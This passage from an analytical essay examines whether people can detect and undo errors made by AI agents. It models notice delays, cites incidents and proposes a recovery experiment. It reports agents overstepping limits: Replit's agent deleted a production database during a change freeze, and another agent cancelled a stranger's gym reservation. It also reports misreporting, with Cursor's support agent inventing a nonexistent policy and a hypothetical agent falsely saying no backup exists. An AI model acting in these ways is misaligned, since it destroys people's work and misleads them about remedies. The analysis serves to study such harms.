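The removed gym member could have complained to the gym only after learning what had happened. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 30 April 2026, and the ABC published its story 102 days later, on 10 August. The class was in the same week as the removal, so anyone who first learned of the removal from the news would have been too late to get the place back.

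In general, repair is useful only if

D + T ≤ L

where D is the time before the affected person learns of the change, T is the time the repair takes, and L is the time after which the repair no longer helps. If the class was five days away, L was 5. With D at 102, even an instant repair would have come too late. A test of an agent's undo function usually measures T alone, because the tester already knows what went wrong.

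Undetected errors are the most common of the four failures in the earlier table. In one incident, a user asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop. The user couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. In another, an Amazon Alexa recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The couple found out only because the employee told them.

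The people at risk may be several steps away from the agent. Lovable, a service whose agent builds websites and applications, produced an access check with reversed logic, which let in the people it should have kept out. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. Those users could have changed a password or watched their accounts more closely, but only if they knew that an application they used had the flaw.

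Sometimes people learn about a failure from the agent that caused it. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database during an explicit freeze on changes, and told the founder only after the deletion was complete. Someone in that position may also have to rely on the agent to find out whether a rollback is possible.

A wrong answer can stop people from using a remedy that exists. Customers of Cursor, which makes programming software, ran into a login bug and wrote to its support service. An AI agent signing as "Sam" told them this was expected behaviour under a policy of one device per customer, which did not exist. Customers took the reply as an official statement, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Those who believed it had no reason to ask for a fix that the company could have made.

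A calculation with invented numbers gives an idea of how much false information might matter. The clinic's agent has deleted a patient's file, and a backup exists that works 95% of the time. The manager asks the agent whether she can get the file back. With probability q, it wrongly tells her that no backup exists, and she believes this 80% of the time. Otherwise she tries the backup. Her chance of recovering the file is

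0.95 × (1 − 0.8q)

She recovers the file in about 80% of cases if the agent is wrong 20% of the time, and in about 49% if it is wrong 60% of the time. The agent's own ability to restore the file is 0.95 in both cases.

If there were no agent to ask and the manager had a 50% chance of thinking of the backup herself, she would succeed 47.5% of the time. In this example, asking the agent helps her unless it is wrong more than 62.5% of the time. However, the calculation leaves out what she does while she believes a wrong answer. She might spend two days retyping the file from paper. If she then finds the backup and restores it over the new file, she may erase whatever she has added since, as happened to the later writer in the rollback tests.

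Better records of the agent's reasoning would make some errors easier to trace. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) observes that an agent that proceeds while unsure typically leaves no record of what it didn't know or what it assumed. The paper proposes making the agent pause when it lacks an input, a check or an authorisation. The pause blocks the next action, identifies what is missing, and creates a record that people can inspect later. In a preliminary evaluation with 144 scenarios and seven model families, enforcing these pauses blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions. The agents remained usable in 75–92% of the scenarios where they had authorisation.

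A pause of this kind might have prevented the removal from the waitlist, because the agent would have had to ask Bird before cancelling somebody else's reservation. But if Bird had approved, the other gym member still would not have been informed. To find out whether people learn of a change soon enough, someone has to measure D for everyone affected and record who told them and whether what they were told was true.

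### Comparing recovery with and without the agent

One experiment could address all three questions. Researchers would set up a realistic clinic system with invented records and recruit volunteers to act as staff and patients. They would choose a set of agent errors in advance, such as a test result in the wrong file, a cancelled appointment, and an overwritten note. For each error, they would start from the same damaged copy of the system and compare three arrangements:

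- The agent alone: the researchers tell the agent what went wrong, and it tries to repair the damage without human help.
- People alone: the researchers switch the agent off, and the volunteers use whatever accounts, backups and helplines a clinic would normally have.
- People with the agent: the volunteers can ask for its help, and it runs as it would in normal use, including any delays, refusals and wrong answers.

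In the two arrangements with people, the researchers would give a third of the volunteers an accurate notice of the error, give a third no notice, and falsely tell a third that repair was impossible. They would explain the deception afterwards. In half of all trials, somebody would add legitimate work between the error and the repair.

The researchers would have to define success from the patient's side. The file must be accurate, later work must be preserved, and the patient must have the result or appointment in time to use it. The researchers would have to measure separately whether the system matches its earlier snapshot and how much time and money each person spent. Staff and patients would need separate scores.

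The results might look like this, with invented figures for the share of errors repaired.

| | Accurate notice | No notice | Told that repair is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 45% | 14% | 9% |
| People with the agent | 85% | 26% | 17% |

The agent alone repairs 90%. The other figures assume that 30% of people notice an error without being told, and that 20% disbelieve the false notice and try anyway.

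With these results, the agent's score of 90% would be a good guide to what people could recover only when they had both an accurate notice and the agent's help. Sending accurate notices would raise recovery with the agent's help from 26% to 85%, far more than any further improvement to the agent's undo function could.

If people with the agent's help recovered nearly as often as the agent alone, even without a notice, measuring the agent's ability would be a reasonable shortcut in that setting. If people alone did almost as well, the clinic could manage without the agent. A large gap between the rows for people with and without the agent's help would mean that recovery depends on the agent's continued cooperation, which matters for whether its help should count as part of people's own power.

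The experiment would be affordable. Researchers would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 80% recovery at the usual 5% significance level. Six groups would take about 480 volunteers, each attempting one repair. The agent-only trials would need volunteers only to judge the outcomes.

A useful addition to the test would be a group that works with the agent for several weeks before losing it. Wang and colleagues describe incidents in which people came to rely on a system for supervision they were still supposed to provide. Staff who have stopped doing a task themselves may recover less often than staff who never had an agent, and a test with new volunteers wouldn't detect that.

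Volunteers acting as patients don't lose real medicine or privacy, so the experiment couldn't measure whether an apology or a payment makes up for a serious harm. It also couldn't include errors that would be dangerous to reproduce. To study those, researchers would still have to rely on incident reports and ask the people harmed what they eventually got back.
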